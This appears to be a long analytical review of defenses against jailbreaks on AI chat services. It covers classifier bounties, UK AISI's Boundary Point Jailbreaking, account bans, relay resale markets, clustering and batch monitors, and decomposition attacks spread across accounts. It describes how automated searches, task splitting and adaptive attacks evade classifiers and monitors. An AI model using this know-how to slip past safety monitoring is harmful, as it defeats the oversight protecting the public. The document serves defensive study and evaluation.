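| Test of the 2026 system | Two stages with a probe, eight forbidden questions | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | None |

Anthropic usually describes the first bounty as "over 3,000 hours", the cautious end of its estimate, which makes it easy to confuse with the public challenge. The timing of the announcements added to the confusion. On February 9, Anthropic's Jan Leike wrote that someone had passed all eight levels of the challenge but nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and The Decoder reported this. In its final results, published on February 13, Anthropic reported that four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

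The first bounty is weak evidence about a usable product, because its prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. The public challenge gave attackers some unrealistic help. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow it, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, and Anthropic noted that on a real service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

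The software developer Simon Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, because a partial one can also expose a worrying gap. In the first bounty, nine reports contained answers with at least half the detail for more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that building a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. But the steps are probably not independent, and an attacker who fails at one can try another jailbreak or look for the answer elsewhere.

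Paid programs may also miss the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside their bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has bypassed the safeguards on every system it has examined. According to Computer Weekly, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

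### What bans would have cost an automated attacker

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployed classifiers using one bit of feedback per query. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and took 800,000 queries and cost about $210 against OpenAI's. The accounts used were exempt from bans. These amounts exclude labor. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with UK AISI's help. The attack draws many flags, so UK AISI concluded that companies need to monitor queries in batches as well as judge each interaction alone.

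On an ordinary account, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. The number of accounts an attacker would lose is

accounts = (queries × share flagged) / flags allowed per account

UK AISI published the number of queries but not the number of flags, and companies don't say how many flags they allow before closing an account. If the classifier flagged half the queries and the service closed each account after ten flags, the attack on Anthropic's classifier would draw 330,000 flags and use up 33,000 accounts, and the attack on OpenAI's would use up 40,000. The next table varies these assumptions for the attack on Anthropic's classifier, and its account prices are also assumed.

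| Share of queries flagged | Flags allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 per account | Cost at $20 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 33,000 | $33,000 | $660,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 3,300 | $3,300 | $66,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 6,600 | $6,600 | $132,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 660 | $660 | $13,200 |

Bans multiply the attacker's $330 cost by three in the cheapest case and by about 2,000 in the most expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated the cost of being flagged in image attacks the same way.

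An attacker could try to draw fewer flags, but each answer would then reveal less. When half the queries draw flags, an answer carries up to one bit. When only one in a hundred does, the answer is nearly always the same and carries about 0.08 bits, so gathering the same information takes 12 times as many queries. The attack would then need about 8.2 million queries and still draw about 82,000 flags. At ten flags per account, the attacker would need 8,200 accounts instead of 33,000. This estimate is rough because it assumes the attack needs a fixed amount of information, which nobody has shown.

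A ban after ten flags would affect honest chemists and biologists more than other honest customers, because their questions more often resemble forbidden ones. If the 2026 system refuses 0.05 percent of queries, an average user would send 20,000 before reaching ten flags. If the classifier flagged 2 percent of a chemist's questions (an assumed rate), the service would close the account after about 500. The service could let flags expire after a month, but that would also allow each of the attacker's accounts ten new flags a month.

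### Resold access and identity checks

A ban works only if replacing the account takes money or effort, and by 2026 there was a large trade in access to American models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that brokers resell Claude to customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in this business. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts. According to its headline, buyers of such access have brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion.

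Relays are services that pass customers' messages to American models through accounts the relay controls, and their prices can be very low. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes one package that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The ten cheapest relays Lenhard tracked had typical discounts of 94 to 98 percent. Some merchants specialize in supplying the accounts, and Lenhard had earlier seen people open accounts in bulk to collect free credit.

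Mass production of accounts for relays pushes the price of an account toward the lower end of the table or below it. A relay may also send many customers' messages through one account, so the account's history no longer reflects one person's behavior. Banning the account then affects the relay and its other customers as well as the attacker. The relay has a reason to drop a customer who keeps getting its accounts closed, but it may not know which customer that is. The reports show that replacement accounts are for sale, but they mostly describe people who want cheap access or live where the service is unavailable. They don't show that people who search for jailbreaks buy accounts by the thousand.

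Anthropic told reporters that it was responding by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke its rules, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Since November 12, 2026, its policy has tied access to where a user lives and who owns a company, with identity checks in some cases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. A passport shows nationality, but the policy depends on residence and ownership, so a Chinese citizen living in a supported country could have a fair complaint about losing an account.

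A service can check the identity of only those users who want help with sensitive subjects, which avoids inconveniencing many people to stop a few. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model made for the life sciences. Under such a scheme, a biologist who has proved who they are and where they work could face fewer blocks, while the strict filter stays in place for everyone else. This helps the honest users who suffer most from false alarms. It also makes a banned account harder to replace, because an attacker needs another identity as well as another account.

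However, the check identifies only the person who opened the account, and someone else could use it through a relay or a borrowed login. A verified biology account would also be worth more to a reseller than an ordinary one, so the service would still have to monitor how people used verified accounts.

### Slower answers

A service could slow attackers by delaying the next answer for one minute after each flag. The attack on Anthropic's classifier, with its 330,000 flags, would then take at least 229 days on a single account. An honest user with a flag rate of 0.05 percent would wait an average of one minute per 2,000 queries, which is much less harmful than a mistaken ban.

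But an attacker can cut the wait from 229 days to a little over two by using 100 accounts in parallel. Under the same assumptions, an attacker facing a ban after ten flags would need 33,000 accounts, so a delay is much weaker than a ban unless the delay is very long or accounts are scarce.

Delaying the ban itself, as in the per-account detector for images, would hide little on a chat service that openly reports each block.

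A third kind of delay would hold each reply until the classifier had processed all of it. The classifier could then evaluate the finished text, and no harmful fragment would reach the user before it blocked the reply. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token reply would appear after ten seconds instead of starting to appear almost at once. Sharma and colleagues treated immediate display as a requirement for a practical system, though a service could accept the wait for the few exchanges that its first stage flags as suspicious.

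### Repairs from a few examples

Some repairs need very little evidence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no fixed defense would withstand persistent attackers. They pointed to image classifiers, where a decade of research on adversarial examples had brought little progress, and proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and block each family of them soon after it appears.

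Researchers tested classifier retraining as a defense against six kinds of jailbreak on three chat models, each with an input classifier. The defender saw one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations for each kind, applying the same approach to other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and on harmless messages. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants that the defender had not seen.

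Peng and colleagues also tried four other repairs. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to filter out, which worked well against attacks of the same kind but much less well against the variants. Generating more variations of each example greatly improved the retrained classifier, while using a more capable model to write them helped less.

The retraining hardly increased refusals of harmless messages. Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before. They also drew their harmless training and test messages from the same collection of conversations, which probably made the result look better than it would on a real service.

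The experiment assumes that the company eventually notices a successful jailbreak, perhaps through a review too slow to run during the conversation. An attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly may leave the company no example to learn from. The variants in the test also came from the researchers, not from attackers probing the repaired classifier. Cutting the success rate fifteenfold, for example from 30 to 2 percent per attempt, may not be enough against someone who can keep trying.

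Repairs and bans can reinforce each other. If a company repairs its classifier every week and each repair forces an attacker to start over, the attacker has to fit 660,000 queries into seven days, or about 65 a minute. Software can easily send queries that fast, so weekly repairs alone would only make the attacker work faster. With bans as well, the attacker would lose more than 4,700 accounts a day under the earlier assumptions.

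Anthropic and OpenAI added defenses against UK AISI's attack before the institute published it. UK AISI considers the attack a general method rather than a single flaw that a patch can remove, and expects better classifiers alone may not stop it. An attacker with enough accounts could run the search again on the repaired classifier, and if the ban rule counts flags separately for each account, each account would have only a few.

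## A monitor that clusters chat queries

A service can detect an attack spread over many accounts only by comparing queries across accounts. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a stateful monitor that does this for agents, which are chat models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. The monitor clusters similar conversations from all users, and when a cluster looks suspicious, a second language model reads several of its conversations together. Six months later, other researchers tested a version of this monitor against automated searches for jailbreaks.

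Brown and colleagues were concerned with decomposition attacks. Their example is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent against thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign later by connecting evidence from separate sessions. The monitor is meant to connect such evidence while an attack is still going on.

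### From single conversations to clusters

Each new request first goes to a standard monitor, which reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An embedding model then turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The stateful monitor compares this vector with the center of every existing cluster. If the nearest center is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the center shifts slightly toward it. Otherwise, the conversation starts a new cluster.

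Comparing a new request only with cluster centers takes far less computation. With a million stored conversations, regrouping them all would mean comparing about 500 billion pairs, and checking the new request against each stored conversation would still take a million comparisons. If the conversations form 10,000 clusters, the monitor makes only 10,000 comparisons.

The second model is slower, so the monitor calls it only when a new request's suspicion score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal, or when several moderate scores have built up in the same cluster. In the second case, the monitor adds the cluster's highest scores, counting exact copies once, and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose it adds three scores and the threshold is 1.5 (both numbers are invented). Conversations from three accounts with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would then trigger a review, though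 none would do so alone.

The second model then reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster and decides whether to allow the new request. It is instructed to give more weight to related evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. About 99 percent of requests don't wait for this step, so they take barely any longer than with the standard monitor.

### How many split attacks it caught

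To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack that splits hacking exercises across separate accounts. A standard monitor reliably caught an attack split up within one conversation, but it caught this one only about 20 percent of the time. The researchers hid the attack conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, mostly records of coding agents at work. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

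| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering caught more attacks at the same false positive rate, or caught the same number with fewer than half the false alarms. It also caught them sooner. At 100 to 1, the researchers' measure of slow detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4.

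An attacker who completes 25 harmful steps may already have done serious damage, and a single refusal doesn't necessarily end an attack. False alarms also outnumber attack conversations at these rates. One stream mixed 272 attack conversations with 27,200 harmless ones, so a false positive rate of 1.47 percent would mean refusals in about 400 harmless conversations. Attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred on a real service, and the advantage of clustering shrank as harmless traffic grew.

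Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They could see its scores and clusters. They found that one attack's requests could end up in several neighboring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version considers a set of related clusters for each request. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's record too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

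Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people developing a jailbreak reused variants of it even after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while activity within the same conversation raised the flagging rate only at first.

### A test against automated searches

If jailbreakers repeat themselves across accounts, the same monitor should hinder an automated search, which repeats itself far more. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026), Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested this with a simplified monitor that judges single queries instead of whole conversations. The attacker sees only whether the service blocked each query. The defender sees all the queries but not which accounts sent them.

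The simplified monitor works as follows.

1. A language model, the query classifier, judges the new query alone and decides whether to block it.
2. An embedding model turns the query into a vector of length one.
3. The query joins the cluster with the nearest center if their cosine similarity is at least 0.6. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
4. When a cluster has five different queries, a stronger language model, the cluster classifier, reads them as a group and decides whether they amount to an attack.
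5. If it decides that they do, the monitor blocks the fifth query and every later query that falls into the cluster.

For vectors of length one, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, and a similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Suppose vectors had only two entries and a cluster contained one query at (1, 0). A new query at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8, so it joins, and the center moves to about (0.95, 0.32). A third query at (0.5, 0.87) has a similarity of 0.5 to the original query but about 0.75 to the new center, so it joins too. A cluster can therefore include queries that would not have matched its first member.

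If the cluster classifier labels a cluster harmless, it reviews the cluster again each time the number of different queries slightly more than doubles, at 11, 23, 47, and so on. A harmless cluster of 1,000 different queries gets only eight reviews. Each review covers at most eight queries, starting with any that the query classifier blocked.

Unlike the image detectors, this monitor can't treat similarity itself as suspicious, because thousands of people may ask a chat model for help with the same kind of cover letter. It needs the cluster classifier to tell a popular request from a repeated attack.

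Sabolić and colleagues used 35 harmful behaviors from HarmBench. They ran a version of PAIR that learned only whether each query was blocked, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an attack from the UK AISI. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) had recommended monitoring queries in batches to defend against BPJ. The table also includes a simpler attack that makes independent attempts without learning from the answers.

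| Attack | Most queries per behavior | Success against the query classifier alone | Success against the clustering monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Independent attempts | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

PAIR succeeded on three of the 35 behaviors, down from 28. The attacks failed because their queries fell into a few clusters, which the cluster classifier soon marked as harmful. The monitor then blocked every query in those clusters, whatever its wording, so the attacker could no longer learn from the answers which wording worked better.

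Sabolić and colleagues took 30 behaviors from the fifth of HarmBench that was hardest for BPJ. This favored the monitor, because harder behaviors take longer searches, which send more similar queries. But the monitor did just as well on ten easier behaviors. BPJ succeeded on none of them within 30,000 queries, and the cluster classifier caught each attack within its first five queries.

The result for PAIR depended more on tuning. A better-tuned version succeeded on about 26 percent of behaviors, and on 49 percent with ten times as many queries. The researchers then improved the query classifier's instructions, which reduced the tuned attack's success rate to zero in a test on 15 behaviors without raising the false positive rate. The 9 percent and zero results therefore depend on how the attack and the classifier were tuned, not just on the monitor's design.

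A success in this test also means less than a jailbreak does elsewhere, because it shows only that the monitor let through a harmful request preceded by the attacker's text. No chat model answered the requests, and one might have refused some of those that got through.

### A million harmless queries

To measure false alarms, Sabolić and colleagues collected real prompts from five public chat datasets. They sent 20,000 harmless queries to fill the monitor's memory, then mixed attack queries with more harmless traffic. The query classifier alone blocked 0.35 percent of harmless queries. Adding clustering raised this to 3.5 percent, even though no one was trying to cause false alarms.

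| For every million harmless queries | Query classifier alone | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by mistake | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| Answered | 996,500 | 965,000 |

The monitor therefore blocks another 31,500 harmless queries per million. If an attacker sends 1,000 queries during the same period and the monitor blocks them all, only one in 36 blocked queries comes from the attacker. A block alone is therefore poor evidence that the sender is an attacker.

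If mistakes fell on queries at random, someone who sends 20 queries a day would have a 51 percent chance of at least one wrongful block each day (1 − 0.965²⁰), compared with 7 percent without clustering. The mistakes are probably less evenly spread. When the cluster classifier wrongly flags a cluster, the monitor blocks everyone who later asks something similar, while people who ask about other things are unaffected. These blocks also don't expire. In the original design by Brown and colleagues, the second model checks each new request, so a harmless request in a suspicious cluster can still get an answer.

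The rate on a real service could be higher than 3.5 percent. The researchers started with about 803,000 prompts and kept only the 560,144 that a strict check found clearly harmless. Among others, the check removed prompts containing mild profanity or role-play templates, which real users often send.

A specialized system might do better. The query classifier in this test was a general-purpose model with written instructions, and its rate of 0.35 percent was seven times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's trained classifiers. The comparison is rough because those classifiers cover a narrower range of subjects. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the cluster classifier might also reduce false alarms, but left this for later work.

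### Clio and a monitor that reads summaries

Anthropic was already grouping conversations across accounts in 2024, but people made the final decisions. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe a tool that summarizes each conversation, turns the summaries into vectors and clusters them. A language model then titles and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

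Clio found abuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster revealed a group of accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also found accounts reselling access to Claude.

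Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic took no automatic action based on a cluster alone. A small number of authorized staff reviewed suspicious clusters first, so a badly grouped conversation took up some of a reviewer's time but didn't block a customer's answer. Human review is too slow to stop a search in progress. Clio also finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse.

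Clustering can also reveal a safety classifier's mistakes. When the researchers compared Clio's ratings with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers, they found harmless clusters that the classifiers often flagged, including résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A service whose monitor blocks whole clusters at once could use the same comparison to look for clusters blocked by mistake.

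Sabolić and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic monitor. It represents each query by three vectors, one for the original text, one for a short summary of the request, and one taken from the internal values of a safety model as it reads the query. A query joins the cluster k that has the highest value of

max over v of (similarity between the query and cluster k in vector v − threshold for v)

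as long as that value is not negative. The threshold is 0.6 for the text and the summary, and 0.7 for the safety model's vector. If a query's similarities to a cluster are 0.45, 0.72 and 0.50, the differences are −0.15, 0.12 and −0.20. The query can join because its summary matches, although its text does not.

The model that judges a cluster reads up to 200 summaries, but not the original text, along with the cluster's growth and the share of its queries that the query classifier blocked. It rates the cluster from 0 to 3, and the monitor blocks clusters rated 3. The monitor also groups clusters under broader headings, as Clio does, and blocks everything under a heading judged harmful. Both this version and the simpler one stopped the standard BPJ attack completely, but this one needs an extra language model call to summarize each query.

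### Three conditions for success

According to Sabolić and colleagues, a clustering monitor has to group an attack's queries together, recognize the group as an attack, and avoid blocking too many ordinary users.

These conditions can conflict. With a low similarity threshold, clusters are large and likely to contain a whole attack, but they also include more harmless queries, which raises the false positive rate. With a high threshold, an attack's queries scatter over many small clusters, and the attack succeeds more often. Raising the number of queries needed to trigger a review from 2 to 20 had little effect on the false positive rate but led to far fewer calls to the cluster classifier, which lowers the cost.

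The cluster classifier runs much less often than the query classifier, so a service could use a more capable model for it. A more capable model would help with the second and third conditions, but it can't detect an attack whose queries never reach it as a group.

Attacks that the researchers adapted to clustering monitors, including the Clio-style one, reached success rates of up to 100 percent, much as adaptive attacks had broken the image detectors. The monitors therefore protect well against existing attack programs but poorly against someone who has studied how the monitors work. They still have some value because many attackers use whatever tools are available.

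The monitor in this test couldn't ban accounts or consider whether an account was new or had been flagged before, though a company could do both. If accounts were banned after ten blocked queries, a standard BPJ attack whose queries were all blocked would lose 25,000 accounts over its full budget. But at a false positive rate of 3.5 percent, an honest user would also reach ten blocks after about 286 queries, so a company would need far fewer false alarms before it could ban people on this evidence.

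Both monitors relied on general-purpose models with written instructions, and a classifier trained for the job might be harder to fool. Both also linked queries by the similarity of their vectors, and a monitor that links them differently might have different weaknesses. Sabolić and colleagues attacked only monitors they had built, not a deployed service, and they didn't measure delays or running costs. Only one of the 35 behaviors concerned chemical or biological harm, the main subject of Anthropic's classifiers.

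### Testing a whole batch

A service can also look for an attack without clustering queries. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes comparing a whole batch of queries with a sample of traffic known to contain no attacks. This comparison, called a two-sample test, checks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source.

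The test has to allow for chance, because two batches of harmless traffic are never identical. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this for a similar test. A number T measures how far a batch differs from the reference sample. Calculating T for many batches of normal data shows how large it gets by chance, and the new batch's T is then compared with those values. If 12 of 1,000 normal batches have a higher T, the new batch has a p-value of 1.2 percent. A service that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5 percent will get a false alarm on about one normal batch in 20.

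The ICML test compares batches using the chat model's hidden states, the internal values the model computes as it reads each prompt. The test scores the batch and identifies the features that make it unusual, which could help an investigator find the queries responsible. On a collection of jailbreak prompts for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also separated the jailbreaks into two groups, direct requests and requests with elaborate framing.

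The main difficulty is that a large batch dilutes the attacker's queries. A much simpler test, which only counts queries flagged by a classifier, illustrates this. Suppose the classifier flags 0.35 percent of harmless queries and half of an attacker's. A normal batch of 10,000 queries has about 35 flags, typically give or take 6. If 100 of the queries come from an attacker, the batch has about 50 more flags than usual, which is easy to notice. A normal batch of a million queries has about 3,500 flags, give or take about 59, so the same 50 extra flags are within the ordinary variation.

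Smaller batches would make that attack easier to detect, but only if the attacker sent the 100 queries close together. Grosso and colleagues say anomalies are hardest to detect when they are rare and resemble normal data. In one of their experiments, anomalies made up 2 to 20 percent of a batch, and an attack on a large chat service could be a much smaller share of its traffic.

A batch test and a clustering monitor make different kinds of mistakes. A service that tested one batch an hour with a 5 percent false positive rate would get about one false alarm a day. Each would take an investigator some time but wouldn't block any customer's query. The test also wouldn't stop an attack by itself, because someone would still have to find the attacker's queries in the batch.

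The service also needs a reference sample that is free of attacks and up to date. If the sample already contains an undetected attack, the test will treat similar attacks as normal. If the sample is old, an election or the start of the school year could change what people ask about and set off a false alarm.

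## Tasks split across accounts that cannot be linked

An automated search for a jailbreak repeats itself, and a monitor can look for the repetition. A decomposition attack splits a task into requests that the service would grant to anyone, so there may be no blocked query to compare later ones with. The requests may not resemble one another either. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who plans to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about ticket security features, home printing, photographs for online listings and resale sites. Ordinary embedding models place these questions far apart.

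In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues measured how much splitting a task helps an attacker. Their method, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, produced 50 biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. A weak model without safeguards split each question, a strong model answered the parts, and the weak model combined the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly and 18.7 percent under the best jailbreak. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6 percent. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and the real gain is about half the apparent one. On models with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks often worked as well as splitting or better.

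Splitting a task across separate sessions also helps the attacker. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks in three ways. The attack succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when all the parts came in one message, 26 percent when they came in successive turns, and 37.4 percent when each part had its own session. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

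### Defenses that see one user's whole history

Brown and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

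They then assumed that the service could link all of a user's queries. A simple monitor would read the latest 30 or so, but an attacker can push the revealing ones out of view by sending harmless queries in between. Their defense instead keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious queries from the user's whole history, and a language model judges that list. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

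Harmless padding still caused many false alarms. When only one in 1,000 of an attacker's queries was harmful and the defense had to catch 90 percent of attacks, 13.9 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 0.3 percent for judging each query alone. About six flags in seven were therefore wrong. (The paper labels this share of wrong flags a false positive rate, but it doesn't show what share of harmless users the defense would flag.)

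Isak and Dressman propose a monitor that records which components of a harmful task each user has obtained, using a list of components written by experts. If one session supplies the first of four components and a later session supplies the third, the record changes from 1000 to 1010, and harmless sessions in between don't dilute it. The monitor flags the user once the record covers a set fraction of a task. This works only for tasks on the list, and it assumes that the attacker keeps one account and doesn't adapt.

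Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lighter design in 2025, a sequential monitor that judges whether the requests so far in a conversation add up to something harmful. Liao and colleagues note that such monitors can work well as long as the whole history is visible in one conversation.

### Matching requests by purpose

Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to place requests for the same hidden task close together, even when their subjects differ. For each new request, it retrieves the closest earlier ones, and a safety model judges them together. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, retrieving five earlier requests instead of one raised detection of harmful requests from 50 to 77 percent. About 91 percent of the flags were correct, but that share would fall on a real service, where attacks are rarer.

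Retrieval worked less well when the store held similar requests made for other purposes. In a store of 50,000 real user queries, the closest match belonged to the right task 96 percent of the time. Adding five of these similar requests for each test request cut that to 77 percent. Liao and colleagues propose their method for finding cases to review, and warn that an attacker could evade it by spreading requests over several accounts.

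Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, designed a monitor for a service with no account data at all. Everyone's requests arrive in one mixed stream, and the monitor has only their text. TwinGate uses two embedding models. One is an ordinary model that captures surface meaning. The designers trained the other to bring the parts of a harmful task together, by minimizing for each part i

L_i = −(1 / |P|) × Σ log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_j / τ)]

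Here z_i is the vector for part i, P is the set of other parts of the same task, and the outer sum runs over every p in P. The inner sum runs over all other requests j in the training batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ is 0.1 and the batch holds one other part, with a similarity of 0.8, and one harmless request, with a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.127. Lowering the harmless request's similarity to 0.2 cuts the loss to 0.002. Harmless requests appear only in the inner sum, so training pushes them away from attacks without pulling them toward each other.

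When a request arrives, TwinGate looks for an earlier one with almost the same surface meaning and, if it finds one, repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it finds the earlier request closest in purpose and blocks the new one if the two are close enough. The first part of a new task normally gets through. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average.

On tasks left out of training, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76 percent of attacks, with a false positive rate below 0.2 percent. A monitor based on the sequential design had a false positive rate above 10 percent in the same test, though it was designed for single conversations, not a mixed stream.

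Blocking one part of an attack may not stop it, so the designers also tested an automated attacker that could retry. It succeeded 99 percent of the time without a defense and 9 percent with TwinGate. Rewording every request raised this to 16 percent, and an attacker who had the monitor's weights reached 18 percent. Extra attempts hardly helped, because failed ones also entered the store and made later ones easier to match.

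One processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. By merging similar entries, TwinGate worked nearly as well with room for a quarter of the traffic, even when the parts of an attack were far apart. A more serious limitation is that the harmless test requests came from general collections of instructions, so the test provides little evidence about honest people who want exactly the same information as an attacker.

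### Two worlds with the same log

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any monitor on a service that can link only some accounts could stop decomposition attacks without blocking too many harmless requests.

Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a program, and the pieces together make a harmful tool. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers outside the service, or the accounts might belong to three strangers with ordinary projects who never share anything. If the wording, times, account details and order of the requests are the same in both cases, the service has the same log.

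The two worlds differ only in what happens after the answers leave the service, so any monitor that works from the log must act the same way in both. If it makes random choices, its chance of blocking a given request is the same in both worlds. Allowing all three requests lets the attacker finish the tool in the first world, while blocking one refuses an innocent customer in the second.

A better language model can't solve this, because even if it identified exactly what each piece is for, its output would be the same in both worlds. Sun and colleagues prove that this also holds for anything else the service computes from the log, including embeddings, risk scores and draft answers. The service needs evidence from outside the log to tell the worlds apart.

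### A single attempt

An inability to tell the two worlds apart doesn't make every defense useless, because a service can still block some requests and accept the mistakes. Sun and colleagues calculated the best possible result for a monitor that knows exactly which piece each request would supply. They first assumed that the attacker requests each piece once, and that nothing visible distinguishes this request from harmless requests for the same piece. The lowest achievable attack success rate is then

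1 − B / D

where B is the average number of these harmless requests that the service blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack.

Suppose a task has three pieces that 10, 20 and 50 harmless users also request. The service has to withhold only one piece, so it chooses the one with the fewest harmless requests, and D is 10. If it may block 1 percent of the 80 harmless requests, B is 0.8. It can then withhold the piece only 8 percent of the time, and the attack succeeds the other 92 percent.

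The service can do better if account history helps distinguish the attacker from honest users. Honest requests for a piece of the task might keep coming from the same established accounts, while the attacker uses new ones. The service can then refuse the piece to unfamiliar accounts and provide it to the rest. In the researchers' data, this stopped every attack while refusing about 0.8 percent of the matched harmless requests. When every honest user also used a new account, stopping every attack required refusing 17.5 percent of those requests.

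Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned the harmless requests to accounts in 800 ways and applied the rule against unfamiliar accounts, with wrongful blocks limited to 1 percent. The median attack success rate was 80 percent.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again after a block has a large advantage. If honest users also retry, up to the same limit of R attempts per piece, the lowest possible attack success rate becomes

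1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β))

Here β is the share of harmless requests that the service blocks, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every attack if everyone tried only once. The table shows the result when β is 1 percent.

| Attempts per piece | Honest users have stable accounts (d = 0.8%) | Typical random grouping (d = 5.06%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 96% |
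| 16 | 92% | 99% |

The rate rises because the service has to block the attacker every time, so it also has to block honest users who look like the attacker every time. Part of the increase comes from counting blocks rather than people, since an honest user refused 16 times counts as 16 wrongful blocks. If the service counts only people who never get an answer, and f is their share, the formula becomes 1 − f/d and the number of attempts no longer matters.

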